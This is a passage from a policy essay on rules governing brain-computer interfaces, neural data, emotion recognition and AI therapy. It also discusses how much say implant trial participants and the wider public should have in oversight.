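### Rules that already treat closeness as special

Lawmakers have already made rules for these systems without agreement on who should oversee them. The table lists rules that specifically address some aspect of closeness to body or mind.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Part of closeness it targets | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on emotion recognition at work and school | In force since February 2025 | Access to feelings | Other settings; moods inferred from the content of a text |
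| Medical device approval | Long established | Entry into the body | Many non-medical products; social pressure |
| Neural data laws in California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana | In force | Access to thoughts | Similar information from other sources; research trials |
| Vermont's law on neurological rights | Signed in May 2026 | Access to and influence on thoughts | No definitions or penalties |
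| Illinois's law on AI therapy | In force since August 2025 | Replacing a human; influence on thoughts | General chatbots that people use for support |
| UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology | Adopted in November 2025 | Access to and influence on thoughts | Not legally binding |

The rules are strictest for technology that enters the body. A company can't sell an implant until it has shown a regulator that the device is safe and works for its stated purpose. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the leading developers are now collecting this evidence. The EU regulates brain-computer interfaces as medical devices, and the European Institute of Bioethics argues that officials should check whether those rules are still adequate.

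Whether a device needs approval depends partly on what it is for. An EEG headband sold for meditation may be almost identical to one that detects seizures, but in the United States only the seizure detector normally needs the FDA's permission. The EU's device rules also cover non-medical devices that stimulate the brain, but not those that only record its activity. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) proposes holding makers of all brain-computer interfaces liable for harm, whatever their intent and whether or not the device is medical.

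Approval also comes before some harms have had time to appear. The review *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* describes long-term monitoring of people with implants as incomplete and proposes following each device from before surgery until the end of its use.

The EU bans software that infers feelings from biometric data, such as a face or voice, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if nothing touches the person. It doesn't cover the use of the same software on shoppers, because lawmakers were especially worried about the power that employers and schools have over people who can't easily refuse. The ban therefore depends on who uses the system as well as on how close it gets to the mind.

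American neural data laws focus on where the information comes from. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares four of them. Connecticut's law covers only signals from the brain and spinal cord. California's also covers nerves in the rest of the body, but not information inferred from non-neural data. Colorado protects neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person, which companies seldom do. Montana has the most detailed consent rules, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026), but Victory notes that they may apply only to companies that handle genetic data, perhaps because lawmakers accidentally carried over a definition from an older law.

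These definitions don't match what people probably want to keep private. Connecticut's law covers the data if a headband detects someone's stress from brain signals, but probably not if a watch infers the same stress from heart rate. A chatbot can learn about the stress just by asking.

The neural data laws also do little about influence. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group, says the laws in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect the data itself, not to regulate AI that uses it, according to Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025). Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further by recognising a right to protection from unauthorised changes to "mental functions critical to personality". But it leaves its key terms undefined,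 and a state council has until 15 January 2027 to propose definitions. The law firm Cooley (2026) reported in February that the bill would have let individuals sue, but the signed act includes no such right.

Illinois's law bars AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, but lets licensed therapists use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. In June 2026, Vermont passed a similar ban on companies offering mental health services through AI alone, according to PPC Land (2026). Both laws keep a professional in charge, which is what most patients want in medicine. But the laws are harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots that people confide in. Illinois exempts religious counselling, although advising people about God was the role Americans least wanted AI to have.

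More rules are likely, since state lawmakers introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). UNESCO's recommendation covers consumer devices as well as medical ones and warns against monitoring employees' brains at work, but it will have little effect unless countries write it into their laws. None of the rules in the table addresses Britons' main worry about care robots, the loss of human company.

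### Whose view counts

The neural data laws give the least protection to people with implanted brain-computer interfaces, whose brains are easiest to read. Most of them got their implants in research studies or clinical trials, which state consumer privacy laws don't cover, according to The Record's *As scientists show they can read inner speech*. What happens to their data depends largely on a consent form. Galen Buckwalter, who has 384 electrodes in his brain as part of a study at the California Institute of Technology, had no right to access his own recordings, so he needed a researcher's help to write a song using the rhythm of his neurons.

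Buckwalter contributed to the BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026), a set of recommendations published on 10 November by people with experience of brain implant trials. They worked with two academics, Amanda van Beinum and Jennifer Chandler, and held online discussions for about a year. The recommendations cover 13 areas, and the coalition hopes they will lead to a binding code of practice.

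Several recommendations would make it easier to join a trial. The coalition wants researchers to be reasonably flexible about eligibility, and doctors to pass on information about trials even if they wouldn't recommend taking part. It also wants candidates to get contact details for other people with implants and help judging whether a trial is credible.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, also reports recommendations on what researchers owe participants. Participants should be paid for their work and have access to their brain data whenever they want, and nondisclosure agreements shouldn't stop them from sharing it with their own doctors. Researchers should also maintain devices for a reasonable time after a trial ends and set aside money for people who need surgery to remove them.

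Ian Burkhart, who cofounded the coalition, knows from experience why the end of a trial matters. A diving accident paralysed him from the chest down, and an implant helped him regain movement in his arm. Surgeons removed the implant in 2021, after seven and a half years, because of an infection, and he lost that movement.

The general public has different priorities. In Pew's survey, most Americans rejected chip implants for faster thinking and wanted strict testing. Pollsters mostly ask healthy people whether implants should exist and for whom, while the coalition mostly deals with how researchers should treat people who already have them. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a device can be strictly tested before it goes on sale and informed patients can still join the trials easily.

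People who don't depend on a system may also misjudge what matters to those who do. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* describes an American experiment on AI that can process welfare claims faster but less accurately. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy, while claimants correctly predicted how much non-claimants cared about speed. If the same is true of brain implants, healthy people will be poor judges of what patients want, and surveying more of them won't help.

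A sensible approach is to give people more say over decisions that affect them more. Participants in brain implant trials should have the most influence over consent forms, brain data and care after a trial. The wider public should have the most influence over issues that affect people without implants, such as whether employers may favour staff with implants or whether taxes should pay for enhancement.

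Some decisions would affect both paralysed patients and healthy people, so neither group should make them alone. For example, if companies sold implants to healthy people, the implants might become cheaper for paralysed patients, but healthy people who didn't want them might come under pressure to get them.

### Objections

Giving users more say could lead to capture, in which a group with a stake in a decision ends up controlling it. People who volunteered for brain surgery are probably keener on implants than most patients are, and some rely on researchers or companies to keep their devices working. Only a small group contributed to the coalition's recommendations, and some of the guidelines are vague, as Newsroom America notes. Chandler calls the document "version one".

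A captured group would be unlikely to make the coalition's recommendations, since many would cost researchers and companies money. Overseers can further reduce the risk of capture by also consulting people who refused an implant, people who had one removed, and caregivers.

Capture is a bigger danger with chatbot companions. Users who are attached to a companion may defend it partly for that reason, and its developer can change how it behaves. Users should still have a say, but regulators also need evidence from relatives and former users.

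Another objection is that majorities know too little to oversee complex technology. The Norwegian experiment suggests that people's views can change a lot in a day of learning and discussion, so ignorance is a reason to inform the public rather than exclude it. But whoever runs the discussion could steer it by choosing the experts and writing the information pack. Arnesen, Tai and Serban report in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that Meta, which sells AI products, helped run a later deliberative poll on AI in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. This doesn't show that the poll was biased, but a regulator should check the materials before relying on a discussion that a company helped organise. Arnesen recommends representative participants, balanced information and a diverse group of experts.

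Although delays harm patients, consultation can happen alongside trials, which take years anyway. The coalition took about a year to draft its recommendations, and developers kept testing implants during that time.

A regulator that can stop a harmful product can take the risk of approving some products sooner. This works better for a chatbot than for an implant, because an implant stays in the patient's head after sales stop.
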